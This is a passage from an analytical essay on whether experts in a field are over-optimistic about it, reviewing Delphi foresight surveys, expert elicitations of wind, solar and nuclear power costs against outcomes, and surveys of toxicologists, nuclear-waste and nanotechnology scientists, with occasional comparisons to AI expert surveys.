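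Austria's science ministry began a survey in 1996 to identify research priorities (*Review and Analysis of National Foresight*). Tichy (2000), in *Marktnischen mit Chancen auf Österreichische Themenführerschaft*, describes about 270 innovations that the organisers had picked because Austria seemed to have a chance in them. They asked some 3,750 experts how important, feasible and desirable each innovation was, and whether Austria could take the lead. Choosing promising topics probably made all respondents more optimistic, but it doesn't easily explain why some were more optimistic than others about the same topic.

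### Who was most hopeful, and about what

In Tichy's analysis, respondents were more optimistic about a topic the more they claimed to know about it. Top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. They were most optimistic about whether an innovation would be realised, how novel it was, and whether their country could lead in exploiting it commercially. The top experts were also more optimistic about organisational innovations, which change how people work together, and about the least pioneering innovations.

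Of these answers, the ones about commercial leadership come closest to optimism about value, though they concern the country's gain rather than humanity's. They are also the easiest to test. Only a few countries can lead in any technology, so if the specialists in every country expect their own to lead, most of them must be wrong, and we can know this without waiting 20 years.

Tichy gives two reasons for the specialists' optimism. The first is their involvement, since people who work on a technology have a stake in its success. The second is that specialists underestimate how hard it is to turn an idea into a working product and get people to use it. An engineer may know how a device works but have little idea how manufacturers, regulators and customers will respond to it.

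Underestimating such obstacles would explain the result for organisational innovations, whose success depends mainly on people changing their habits. It explains the result for business experts less well. Companies deal with production costs and reluctant customers, so their staff should see these obstacles sooner than academics do. Business experts were still more hopeful than academics, so their involvement probably played a part.

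Tichy's finding that the gap was widest for the least pioneering innovations is harder to interpret. If specialists were simply giving their field the benefit of the doubt, the gap should be widest for the most novel ideas, where the evidence is thinnest. Kuwahara and colleagues cite a similar finding by Shrum, who interviewed more than 100 experts in the 1980s and found that they overrated their own work more in the less innovative areas. People in an unglamorous field may feel a greater need to defend it, but they may also know which modest improvements are nearly ready for sale, including some that outsiders may never have heard of.

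The German questionnaire would allow a sharper test of Tichy's second reason because its topics cover different stages of a technology's life, with 344 about development and 239 about widespread use. If specialists mainly misjudge how technologies spread, they should be more optimistic than other respondents by a wider margin on topics about widespread use than on topics about development.

Some specialists may not have believed their own answers. Kuwahara and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown share of answers may be "strategic signals", especially if participants expect a survey to influence policy. Ministries had commissioned both surveys, and most of the German respondents did research for a living. Telling a ministry that one's subject is feasible, novel and a chance for national leadership is much like writing a grant application. Anonymity protects respondents from embarrassment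 but doesn't remove the temptation to exaggerate, because an exaggerated answer still shifts the group's result.

### Wishful thinking in Delphi panels

Later researchers tested more directly whether panellists expect what they want. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi studies. Compared with neutral developments, participants rated desirable ones as more probable and undesirable ones as less probable. The difference shrank over the rounds but didn't always disappear. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, a later review, also lists desirability among the influences on the initial estimates panellists make before seeing anyone else's.

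This pattern could appear even if the forecasts were right. Desirable developments may be more likely, since people work to bring them about and pay for them. A better test is whether, among people asked about the same development, those who want it most also think it most likely. Even if they do, the belief could have caused the desire, since people may talk themselves into liking what they expect.

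Wishful thinking also doesn't require a stake. Almost everyone wants a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, including people who wouldn't profit from one. If everyone wants an outcome equally, the bias should raise everyone's estimates without creating a gap between specialists and others. Wishful thinking can produce the gap that Tichy found only if specialists want their technologies to succeed more than other people do, or are more easily swayed by what they want. The Austrian survey had respondents rate both the desirability of innovations and their own knowledge, so its data could show whether top experts were more optimistic than other respondents who found an innovation equally desirable.

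Ecken and colleagues worry most about panels whose members strongly want the same outcome. Showing such a panel its own average answer can't correct the bias, because the average is biased too. They propose measuring the bias after the survey and publishing it with the forecasts, so that readers can see which results may be affected.

### More hopeful or too hopeful?

Tichy's comparison shows that top experts were more optimistic than other respondents. Calling them over-optimistic means judging them against the less specialised respondents, who may have been too pessimistic. If top experts expect a technology in 2004, everyone else expects it in 2008, and it arrives in 2004, then the top experts were right and their greater optimism came from knowledge. Only comparing the forecasts with outcomes can show whether top experts were over-optimistic, as is also true of forecasts of energy costs.

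Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, went back to the British programme of the 1990s to assess its experts' estimates. Japan has the longest record for this kind of check, because its government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971 and has had expert panels grade the old forecasts. IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the status of the topics roughly 20 years after each of the first five surveys (all figures are percentages):

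| Survey | Year of grading | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1989 | 28 | 36 | 36 |
| 2nd | 1994 | 21 | 63 | 16 |
| 3rd | 1999 | 20 | 51 | 29 |
| 4th | 2004 | 16 | 55 | 29 |
| 5th | 2009 | 10 | 58 | 32 |

The fifth survey is the most relevant here because the German organisers translated its topics for their own survey. By 2009, about two-thirds of the topics had come true at least in part, but only a tenth had come true fully.

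The fall in full realisation from 28% to 10% doesn't show that Japanese experts became worse forecasters. Topics the experts expected within about ten years made up 24% of the first survey but less than 2% of the fifth, so the later panels had fewer easy questions. Later surveys also had more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which graders often mark as partly realised because it is hard to say when use has become widespread.

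None of these figures measures how many topics were realised on time. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, explains that the reviewers didn't compare expected with actual years, because it is often difficult to say exactly when a topic was realised. Some topics also weren't due yet, but forecasts in these surveys typically lay 15 to 20 years ahead, so many of the fifth survey's topics should have been realised by the end of 2009. If only half of them were due, at most one in five of those had been fully realised. The experts were therefore far too optimistic if only full realisation counts, though they did quite well if partial realisation is included.

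The verdict therefore depends on what the graders accepted as partial success, and they were sometimes generous. In 2009 they graded as partial successes a topic about people restoring the balance of the earth's heat budget and another about explaining why individuals age and using the knowledge in therapy. The graders were experts whom the organisers had recruited for a new round of the same survey. They had some reason to think well of their fields' progress, so self-interest could have influenced the grading as well as the forecasts.

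The choice of which topics to grade also made the first survey look more accurate than it was. *The 5th Technology Forecast*, a summary by NISTEP, the Japanese institute that ran the later surveys, reports that reviewers graded 530 of the 644 topics and found that 64% had come true at least in part. The reviewers seem to have included topics due in 1992 or later only if these had already come true. This added early successes but no possible failures, so the share that came true among topics already due must have been lower.

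Japanese experts repeatedly predicted that a practical way to stop cancers from spreading through the body was a decade or two away. In 1977, they expected one by 1993. The next three surveys moved the date to 1999, 2002 and 2007 at the earliest. In the ninth survey, published in 2010, experts expected a drug to be developed in 2023 and to be in general use in 2032.

Other forecasts were too cautious. Yokoo found that 20–30% of the topics that experts expected to come true after the grading date had already done so, at least in part. In the life sciences, 29 of the 46 such topics in the fifth survey had at least partly come true by the end of 2009, but only one or two each had in energy and space. Just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, a Japanese panel predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would be possible in 2015. A general bias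 towards optimism would not produce such errors, although generous grading may have inflated their number.

Specialists can underestimate technical difficulties within their own subject, as well as the practical obstacles that Tichy claims they overlook. Japanese reviewers most often blamed failed forecasts on technical problems, which specialists should be best at foreseeing. In medicine and health care, technical problems accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures. Cost mattered more in transport, energy and construction, and social obstacles were more common among the topics of the 1970s.

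A forecast can fail even when people get the benefit they expected. Experts in the fifth survey expected a digital telephone network called ISDN to connect almost every country by 2004. It never did, because another technology took its place, but people still got the worldwide connections that ISDN was meant to provide.

The Japanese results describe each panel as a whole, so they can't show whether top experts are too hopeful. Testing that would require comparing the forecasts of top experts and less specialised respondents with what happened, topic by topic. The graders would need to come from outside the field, or at least not know who made each forecast.

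### A narrow panel or a broad one

Tichy considers self-rating a sound way to identify experts but advises organisers not to rely only on those who rate themselves highest. He recommends a fair mixture of people with different levels and kinds of knowledge and different employers. He sees this mixture as an advantage of large Delphi surveys over small panels of specialists.

A panel limited to specialists leaves out the people most likely to notice obstacles outside the specialists' own work, and its members may share a stake in the field. Broadening the panel makes its forecasts less precise, because people who know little about a topic tend to follow the majority and can outnumber a specialist who knows that a breakthrough is close. Yokoo cites the cloning forecast as an example of a panel's median hiding a far-sighted minority.

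Adding less specialised people makes a forecast more accurate only if their errors are smaller than the specialists' or go in the opposite direction. Mixing superforecasters with AI experts would have made the forecasts of AI test scores worse, because the superforecasters underestimated them even more than the experts did. But Kuwahara and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding an especially knowledgeable person to a Delphi group made its estimates less accurate. Knowledgeable participants can therefore make a group's forecast more or less accurate, and organisers can't know in advance which will happen.

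Kuwahara and colleagues suggest encouraging well-informed specialists to judge areas in which they aren't active. A chemist who follows battery research but doesn't do any knows much of what battery researchers know but has little of their stake in the field. Such people can be hard to find. According to Times Higher Education's *Defining the tools for Foresight job* (1995), the British organisers used co-nomination, in which experts name other experts, because many people wanted the programme to look beyond the usual members of government committees. Co-nomination reaches new people, but colleagues are most likely to name someone prominent in the field, who probably has a large stake in it.

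A broad panel can also serve purposes other than accuracy. Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022), in *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, report that such surveys average about 2,000 participants. They suspect that political aims shaped the surveys' design, including the need to show that many experts took part. They also criticise how large surveys collect participants' reasons and pass them on between rounds. Without reasons, a panellist who sees that others expect a later date can't tell whether they know of an obstacle or are guessing.

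Organisers can publish the answers separately by respondents' level of knowledge and employer, as Müller and Bostrom did for their four groups of AI experts, so that readers can see how much the result depends on who answered. A large difference between top experts and well-informed outsiders would be a reason to ask both groups for their arguments before trusting either forecast.

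## Experts' forecasts of energy technology costs

Tichy found top experts in business the most optimistic, but he compared them with less specialised respondents, not with later outcomes. Energy surveys allow a better test because research teams have, since the late 2000s, asked experts in companies, universities and public laboratories the same questions about the future costs of energy technologies, and some of those costs are now known.

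### Low, middle and high estimates

The teams use expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical judgments from specialists. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate of a future cost. The expert thinks there is a 10% chance that the true cost will be below the low estimate, a 10% chance that it will be above the high one, and an equal chance that it will be above or below the middle one.

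If experts judge their own uncertainty well, the true cost should fall between their low and high estimates about eight times in ten. It usually does so less often, because overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow. *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies* (Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues, 2018) reviews more than 20 elicitations and describes how teams try to prevent this. Some teams ask about extreme outcomes before asking for a middle estimate, which could anchor experts to today's cost.

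The studies in the review had 18 experts on average, and one had only three. Verdolini and colleagues argue that the variety of experts matters more than the number, because experts on a new technology share most of their knowledge and each one after the first three or four adds little. But with so few people, the result depends heavily on whom the researchers pick. Five of the studies included no experts from industry, and three included none from universities.

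### Nuclear power

Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, combined three elicitations covering 67 experts. Thirty Europeans and 25 Americans answered online, and 12 people filled in a questionnaire at a meeting with a team from Carnegie Mellon University. The experts estimated the 2030 cost of building several types of reactor, excluding interest during construction. On average, their low, middle and high estimates were about $3,800, $4,900 and $6,500 per kilowatt of capacity. Individual middle estimates ranged from about $500 to more than $14,000.

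To separate the effect of an expert's employer from other influences, the team fitted an equation of this form:

$$\ln y = \alpha + \beta \ln R + \gamma_1 C + \gamma_2 P + \gamma_3 U + \delta T + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the expert's middle estimate, $R$ is the yearly public research budget the expert had to assume, and $T$ is the reactor type. $C$ is 1 for company experts, $P$ is 1 for experts at public institutions, and $U$ is 1 for experts in the United States; each is 0 otherwise. Because the equation uses logarithms, a coefficient $\gamma$ means that estimates differ by a fraction $e^{\gamma} - 1$.

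| Comparison | Coefficient | Difference in expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Company experts with academics | 0.312 | 37% higher |
| Public-sector experts with academics | 0.141 | 15% higher |
| US experts with European experts | −0.220 | 20% lower |

The paper reports these differences as roughly 32%, 14% and 22%. These figures are the coefficients read directly as percentages, a common shortcut that is less accurate for large differences.

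Company experts were the least hopeful about nuclear costs and academics the most hopeful, the reverse of what Tichy found. Díaz Anadón and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more about wages, materials, licences and permits, which academics rarely have to deal with. European experts also expected higher costs than American ones, which fits this explanation, because European companies had built reactors more recently and their projects had gone over budget.

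Self-interest could also make a company expert give a high estimate, for example to justify a subsidy. Academics and laboratories have a stake in public research funding. The experts who answered online recommended public research budgets of 1.5 to 20 times the existing one. But their answers imply that doubling the budget would lower costs by only about 6% (the paper's figure, from the same shortcut, is 8%). Experts exaggerating to win grants would probably have predicted a larger reduction.

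The differences between employers are less certain than the paper's tiny p-values suggest, because the analysis treats its 393 estimates as independent. They came from only 67 people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. When 17 of the experts later met to explain their reasoning, only a few changed their estimates, by small amounts, so most of the disagreement remained.

### Employers and confidence in other technologies

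The pattern in nuclear power doesn't hold for energy in general. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence* (Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, 2017) combined 16 elicitations involving 169 experts on nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from plant matter, and carbon capture at power stations. Academics gave lower best-case costs than company experts for nuclear power and carbon capture, but higher ones for biofuels. Their estimates for solar power didn't clearly differ. Company experts didn't give the lowest costs for most technologies, though they should have if a company salary made experts optimistic.

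Nemet and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what information each group had. Solar companies in Europe and the United States had installed a lot of equipment by then, and academics could follow the results, so both groups had similar information. Nuclear companies had built little, and academics knew less about what building involved.

Employers also differed in how sure they were. The study measured an expert's uncertainty as the distance between the high and low estimates divided by the middle one:

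$$\text{uncertainty} = \frac{P_{90} - P_{10}}{P_{50}}$$

Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of company experts. Most of this difference came from nuclear power, where the 2013 study had found no such difference, so academics may not give wider ranges in general. If they do, a panel of mostly company staff will appear more certain than a mixed one even when their middle estimates agree.

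How the team surveyed experts mattered more than who employed them. Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post, mainly because their low estimates were lower. A good interviewer may get experts to imagine successes they would otherwise leave out. The difference could also be a selection effect, if people who agree to a long interview are more open-minded to begin with.

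### Wind power: the forecast

The largest elicitation in the 2018 review was about wind. For *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016), Wiser, Jenni and colleagues invited 482 specialists, mostly from Europe and North America, in late 2015, and 163 (34%) answered. The respondents forecast the levelised cost of wind power, the average price per unit of electricity that would pay for building, running and financing a wind farm over its life.

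Before sending out the survey, the organisers and several outside specialists had picked 42 people as leading experts, of whom 22 answered. They expected costs to fall further by 2030 than the other respondents did (median falls since 2014, in percent):

| Type of wind power | Leading experts | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 27 | 24 |
| At sea, fixed to the seabed | 35 | 29 |
| At sea, floating | 38 | 15 |

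The gap for floating turbines is large, but only 44 survey respondents answered that part, and nobody was selling the technology commercially yet. The other two gaps are modest. In all three cases, the most eminent specialists expected the most progress, as Tichy would have predicted.

Wind equipment manufacturers expected smaller near-term cost reductions than other respondents did, especially for offshore wind. They may have known about problems in their factories. They also had a commercial reason to be cautious, since customers who expect much cheaper turbines soon may delay buying or demand a discount. Forecasts otherwise differed little by type of employer. Wiser and colleagues point out that this could mean either that there was little bias or that nearly everyone in the field shared the same bias.

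The blog Science 2.0 suspected the respondents of bias in favor of wind power. It called them "wind energy evangelists" and compared the survey to asking how great something is on a scale of 9 to 10. Wiser and colleagues, who ran the survey, had already warned that wind experts might be too optimistic about wind's future, and that this could be known only in hindsight.

### Wind power: the outcome

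*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports that the cost of onshore wind power fell by 28% to 36% from 2014 to 2019, depending on the source. The cost of offshore wind power fell by 28% to 49%.

To compare the forecast for wind on land with the outcome, set the cost in 2014 at 100. The respondents outside the leading group expected a fall of 24% by 2030, to 76. If the cost had fallen by the same percentage every year, it would have reached the following level by 2019, after 5 of the 16 years:

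$$100 \times 0.76^{5/16} \approx 92$$

The table repeats this calculation for the leading experts and for the low estimate, which respondents thought had a 10% chance of being too high.

| Cost of wind power on land (2014 = 100) | 2019 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Other respondents, middle estimate | 92 | 76 |
| Leading experts, middle estimate | 91 | 73 |
| All respondents, low estimate | about 85 | about 60 |
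| Actual cost | 64–72 | |

By 2019, onshore wind power was already cheaper than either group's middle estimate for 2030. Its cost had fallen by 6% to 9% a year, while the middle forecast implied less than 2%. The experts had made their careers in wind power, yet they badly underestimated how fast its cost would fall. *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021), from Berkeley Lab, which led the surveys, says that the experts "got it wrong".

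Some of the error arose because the survey told the experts to ignore changes in interest rates and the price of materials such as steel, both of which fell. But Wiser and colleagues estimate that this accounts for perhaps 5% of the cost, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. The experts also underestimated how quickly the technology would advance. In five years, turbines grew nearly half as much as the experts had expected in 16. Governments increasingly awarded contracts by auction, which put downward pressure on prices, and the experts may have underestimated that pressure.

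The leading experts were more optimistic than their less eminent colleagues, but not optimistic enough. Comparing the two groups in 2015 would have wrongly suggested that the leading experts were too optimistic. Their offshore forecasts were also more accurate than other people's. An expert's type of employer was not statistically related to the accuracy of their forecasts.

Wiser and colleagues found that the more optimistic experts were more accurate, but we can't tell from one unexpected fall in costs whether they were insightful or just enthusiastic. When costs fall faster than almost anyone predicted, whoever predicted the largest fall comes closest in either case.

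The outcome also doesn't prove that wind experts had no self-interest bias, because their stake might have raised forecasts that would otherwise have been even more cautious. Other forecasts published at the time provide a rough check. The experts predicted larger cost reductions for onshore wind than most of those forecasts, but smaller ones for offshore wind. A general wish to promote wind power should have made them more optimistic about both.

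Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 respondents, who expected percentage savings similar to those forecast in 2015, but from a much lower starting cost. Their forecast implied that the cost of onshore wind would fall by 13% each time the world's total wind capacity doubled, much less than the 35% to 46% per doubling of the previous five years. The 2015 forecast for 2030 can't be checked yet, and a rise in costs after 2019 would make it look more accurate.

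### Solar power, nuclear power and the record as a whole

Some other energy technologies followed the same pattern as wind power. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' earlier forecasts for six energy technologies with their costs in 2019. They also tested simple models that extend past trends. Some used Wright's law, under which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Others used a version of Moore's law, under which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

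The models' middle forecasts were closer to the true costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. But both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Self-interest can't explain the models' errors. Meng and colleagues point instead to changes across the whole energy sector that past trends didn't contain, and the experts may have missed the same changes. The models also weren't more accurate for every technology. For onshore wind, Wiser and colleagues calculate that extending the historical trend from 2014 would have been about as inaccurate as the experts' median forecast.

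Solar power is the best-known example of forecasts that were too cautious. Most of the solar elicitations that Verdolini and colleagues review took place before 2010, when prices began to fall rapidly. The experts expected costs to keep falling at about their long-term rate. In 2018, Verdolini and colleagues still thought the fast decline might be temporary, in which case the experts would have been right about the long run. *Clean technology cost projections*, a more recent collection of cost data, cites evidence that many forecasts remain too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

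Concern for their reputations may be one reason experts make forecasts close to the existing trend. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast.

Nuclear power seems to show the opposite pattern. Its construction costs had mostly risen, but the median expert in the elicitations expected them to stay close to their 2010 level. Verdolini and colleagues say that this may be optimism, or that experts may have had good reasons to think better research and licensing would stop the increases. The forecasts are for 2030, so nobody can check them yet. However, Meng and colleagues' models predict lower 2030 costs than elicitations do for technologies made of many small, repeated units, and higher costs for other technologies, which presumably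 include large reactors. If reactor costs keep rising, the company experts, who gave the highest estimates, will have been the most accurate.

Clean energy specialists can also be too optimistic, as the climate experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament were about hydrogen and carbon removal. We therefore can't tell which way to correct a forecast just from knowing that the forecaster works in the field.

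It may be better to ask experts about things they can observe directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked specialists how complex a technology's parts were and how much each had to vary from site to site. The team then used past technologies with similar features to estimate how fast costs would fall. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. The team already knew those costs when it ran the test, so forecasting the costs of new technologies will be a harder test.

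### Cost and value

All these comparisons depend on what Verdolini and colleagues call the clarity test. A question passes if everyone could agree on the answer once the event has happened. Questions about the cost of electricity from wind farms pass fairly well, though published estimates of how much this cost fell between 2014 and 2019 differ by eight percentage points for onshore wind and 21 for offshore wind.

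Facts alone couldn't settle Pew's question about whether AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. In 2044, two people could agree on every fact about jobs, medicine and elections and still disagree about whether the effect had been good, because they care about different things or belong to groups that fared differently.

The levelised cost of wind power also leaves out the benefit of lower carbon emissions and the harm to birds and to neighbours' views. An engineer could overestimate the price of a turbine and still be too optimistic about how people will feel living next to it. The wind forecasts are therefore most like forecasts of AI test scores, which AI experts also set too low. They show that insiders can underestimate what their technology will achieve, but those insiders may still overestimate how much good it will do.

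Part of the question about AI's value can be tested, because surveys such as LEAP already ask for forecasts of things that statisticians measure, including life expectancy. Researchers can later check whether any group of experts was too optimistic. People will still have to decide how many lost jobs a longer life is worth, and a record of accurate forecasts doesn't qualify an expert to decide that for them.

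## Scientists' views of risk from chemicals, nuclear waste and nanotechnology

Surveys of scientists about chemicals, nuclear waste and nanotechnology are more like surveys about the value of AI than the energy studies are, because they asked scientists to judge harms and benefits rather than forecast costs. Several also compared scientists with similar training but different employers, which tests the effect of self-interest better than comparing experts with the public does.

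### Toxicologists and the public

For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) gave the same questionnaire to toxicologists and members of the public. In a shortened version of the paper, Neil (formerly Kraus), Malmfors and Slovic report that 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, completed the questionnaire.

The public tended to think of chemicals as either safe or dangerous and paid little attention to the dose. Fewer than half of the Portland residents, and fewer than a quarter of people in a later national sample, recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical doesn't make a person likely to get cancer. Thinking otherwise is a factual mistake, so some of the gap between toxicologists and the public must come from a difference in knowledge. General education didn't close the gap, since college graduates answered only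 slightly more like toxicologists than other people did.

Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada for *Intuitive Toxicology II*. In 1993 they wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian toxicology society, and they compared the 150 (31%) who replied with 1,506 adults from a telephone survey the year before. Of the toxicologists, 83% agreed that chemicals had improved our health more than they had harmed it, and the public was much more negative. The public was also more likely to choose "high risk" for 36 of the 38 hazards on a list that included crime, street drugs and car accidents, so a stake in chemicals can't explain why toxicologists were less worried about nearly everything.

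### Toxicologists in companies and universities

Toxicologists rely on animal tests to predict what a chemical will do to people, and the surveys included two statements about these tests. One said that an animal's reaction to a chemical is a reliable predictor of a human's. The other said that if a study shows that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. For *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) put both statements to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society, of whom 312 (36%) replied. The table shows the percentage of toxicologists who agreed, by employer:

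| Statement | Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal reactions predict human ones | Canada | 68 | 72 | 68 |
| Animal reactions predict human ones | Britain | 52 | 37 | 50 |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | US | 22 | 49 | 53 |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | Canada | 42 | 58 | 56 |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | Britain | 30 | 39 | 35 |

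In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the least willing to accept a finding of cancer. But in Britain they trusted animal tests in general more than academics did, and Neil and colleagues found the same in the United States. Among British industry toxicologists, agreement with the statement about cancer was 22 points lower than with the general one, while among academics it was two points higher. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, in which people trust a method less when its result is unwelcome.

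The toxicologists may also have had good reasons for their views. Laboratories often give animals very high doses, and 86% of the British respondents thought that cancer studies overstate the risk to humans because of effects found only at such doses. Industry toxicologists had done more product testing than academics and may have seen more false alarms. British government toxicologists had no products to sell, but their agreement with the statement about cancer was also 15 points lower. They too had more experience of assessing risks than the academics.

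On the cancer statement, industry and university respondents differed by 16 points in Canada and 10 points in Britain. Either difference could be due to chance, but combined they are about two standard errors from zero. The American difference is larger, at 27 points, and in the same direction, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

Members of one professional society have mostly had similar training, so they differ much less in knowledge than experts and the public do. If members who work for chemical manufacturers still interpret the same rat study more favourably than other members do, ignorance of toxicology is probably not the reason.

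But toxicologists choose their employers, and someone who thinks most chemicals are harmless is more likely to take a job at a company that makes them. In the British survey, academics were more likely than industry toxicologists, by over 15 points, to see a moderate or high risk in six hazards. Three of these were prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs and chemical pollution at work, where companies have an obvious interest. The other three were alcoholic drinks, nuclear reactors and suntanning. Few chemical or drug companies gain if people think suntanning is safe, and those that sell sunscreen lose. The industry toxicologists seem to have been less worried about risk in general, which suggests that calmer people had gone into industry. Years in a company could also make people calmer about everything, so the survey doesn't rule out an effect of the employer.

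Sex explains little of the difference. Women gave higher ratings of risk, and they made up 38% of the academics but 23% of the industry toxicologists. Even if women had been 20 percentage points more likely than men to see a risk, the different proportions of women would produce a gap of only three points between the two groups.

### Nuclear waste

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers from different fields and employers. The sample is evidently the same one described in an earlier report, *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues. The team wrote to 1,513 Colorado and New Mexico members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a society for all the sciences. Two-thirds replied, more than four times the response rate of AI Impacts' 2023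 survey. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal laboratory in New Mexico, paid for the work.

The team put the same questions to four other groups. The table shows the percentage of each who saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk at each stage:

| Group | Producing nuclear energy | Temporary storage of waste | Transport of waste | Permanent storage of waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 26 | 31 | 28 | 25 |
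| State legislators | 28 | 36 | 27 | 27 |
| Business association members | 29 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Public | 52 | 59 | 65 | 56 |
| Sierra Club members | 69 | 67 | 71 | 69 |

The respondents also took a short test on radiation. Scientists scored highest and the public lowest. Members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, scored almost as well as the business people and legislators but were about twice as likely to see a large risk. Knowledge of radiation therefore can't explain the difference between those groups.

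Within each group, however, people who scored higher saw less risk. This was true even of the Sierra Club members, who had no professional reason to think well of nuclear power. Their result is some of the best evidence that knowledge can make people less worried about a technology, because their loyalties should make them more worried. But it is only a correlation, and people who find radiation frightening may avoid reading about it. A short test of facts also can't measure whether someone understands how a waste site might fail.

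Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants.

Having a stake in the outcome could explain both differences. The nuclear industry hires more physicists and engineers than biologists, and the federal government had large nuclear facilities in both states. State and local governments had to deal with residents who didn't want the waste. The split between federal and state scientists is especially suggestive because both groups were public employees and neither would have profited personally from a waste site.

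Scientists' disciplines could also affect their views of risk through what they know. A physicist understands how a container holds radioactive material, and a biologist understands what the material does to cells if it gets out. Each may give more weight to the part they understand, which would be a difference in judgment that involves no self-interest. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997), an article on scientists from the same society and states, found that sex and field of research had separate effects on perceived nuclear risk. The difference between disciplines therefore isn't just a result of more women working in the life sciences.

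Political ideology seems to explain the least. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that it was an important predictor of perceived risk among legislators but not among scientists. Wider attitudes mattered more. Life scientists saw more environmental risk of every kind and strongly opposed imposing risks on people who hadn't consented. Views about consent, a moral question that training in physics or biology doesn't settle, also differed by employer. Because the differences extended well beyond nuclear waste, a general outlook that scientists bring to their field and employer, or acquire there, fits the results better than a stake in nuclear power alone. The outlook and the stake may well reinforce each other.

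### Nanotechnology: more hope and two greater worries

Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter on the scale of atoms and molecules, was new enough in 2007 that most Americans had hardly heard of it. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) compared 363 US nanotechnology researchers with 1,015 US adults. They searched more than 90,000 publications and contacted the roughly 1,000 American lead or contact authors whose work in the field had at least five citations. They left out students, who were hard to trace. About 40% of the scientists and 31% of the public responded.

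This sample is more senior than AI Impacts' lists of authors. Selecting cited authors excludes people from other fields who published one paper on the subject, but it also selects those with the most to lose if the technology gets a bad reputation.

The scientists were more hopeful than the public about benefits such as better medical treatment and a cleaner environment. They were less worried about five of the seven risks in the survey: loss of privacy, loss of jobs, terrorism, an arms race and self-replicating robots. But they were more worried about the other two. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, 20% of scientists and 15% of the public were concerned about new pollution, and over 30% of scientists and 20% of the public about health. Given the sample sizes, chance could just about explain the difference on pollution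 but not the one on health.

AI researchers, like nanotechnology researchers, are hopeful about benefits and worried about some risks. The nanotechnology result is more striking, because those researchers worried more than the public about harms their own materials might do directly, and less about harms that depend on employers, governments or criminals. Scientists who wanted to protect their field would be expected to play down pollution and illness first. Scheufele says the scientists' message was "we don't know", because nobody had done the research. That uncertainty is a reason for concern and also an argument for more research money, but many of these scientists made materials for a living and would not have received much of the funding for safety studies.

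The difference between the two groups may reflect the public's lack of concern as much as the scientists' concern. Scheufele and colleagues point out that scientists, officials and campaigners had debated the health risks with little news coverage. Many people may therefore have been unconcerned because they hadn't heard of the risks.

An Australian survey from 2013 had the opposite result. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* (Capon, Gillespie and colleagues, 2015) reports that 66% of the public agreed that manufactured nanomaterials were a risk to their health, compared with 27% of academics in the field. The public was also more worried about every product listed, from food to tennis racquets. The interviewers had just told people that these particles were already in over 1,000 products, including cosmetics and food containers, which may have alarmed those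 hearing of them for the first time. The question also asked about "my health", which may have lowered the academics' figure, as the word "personally" may have done in the Aachen study. Whether scientists appear more or less worried than the public may therefore depend on small differences in wording.

Members of the Australian public who were more familiar with nanotechnology saw less risk in it, but even the most familiar were more worried than the academics. Familiarity meant only having heard of the subject, talked about it and looked it up, so the remaining gap with the academics could still come from their expertise or from their stake in nanotechnology. Only one of the 20 or so business respondents saw a risk to their health. We would expect this if having a stake makes people see less risk, but the sample is very small.

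### People who make nanomaterials and people who test them

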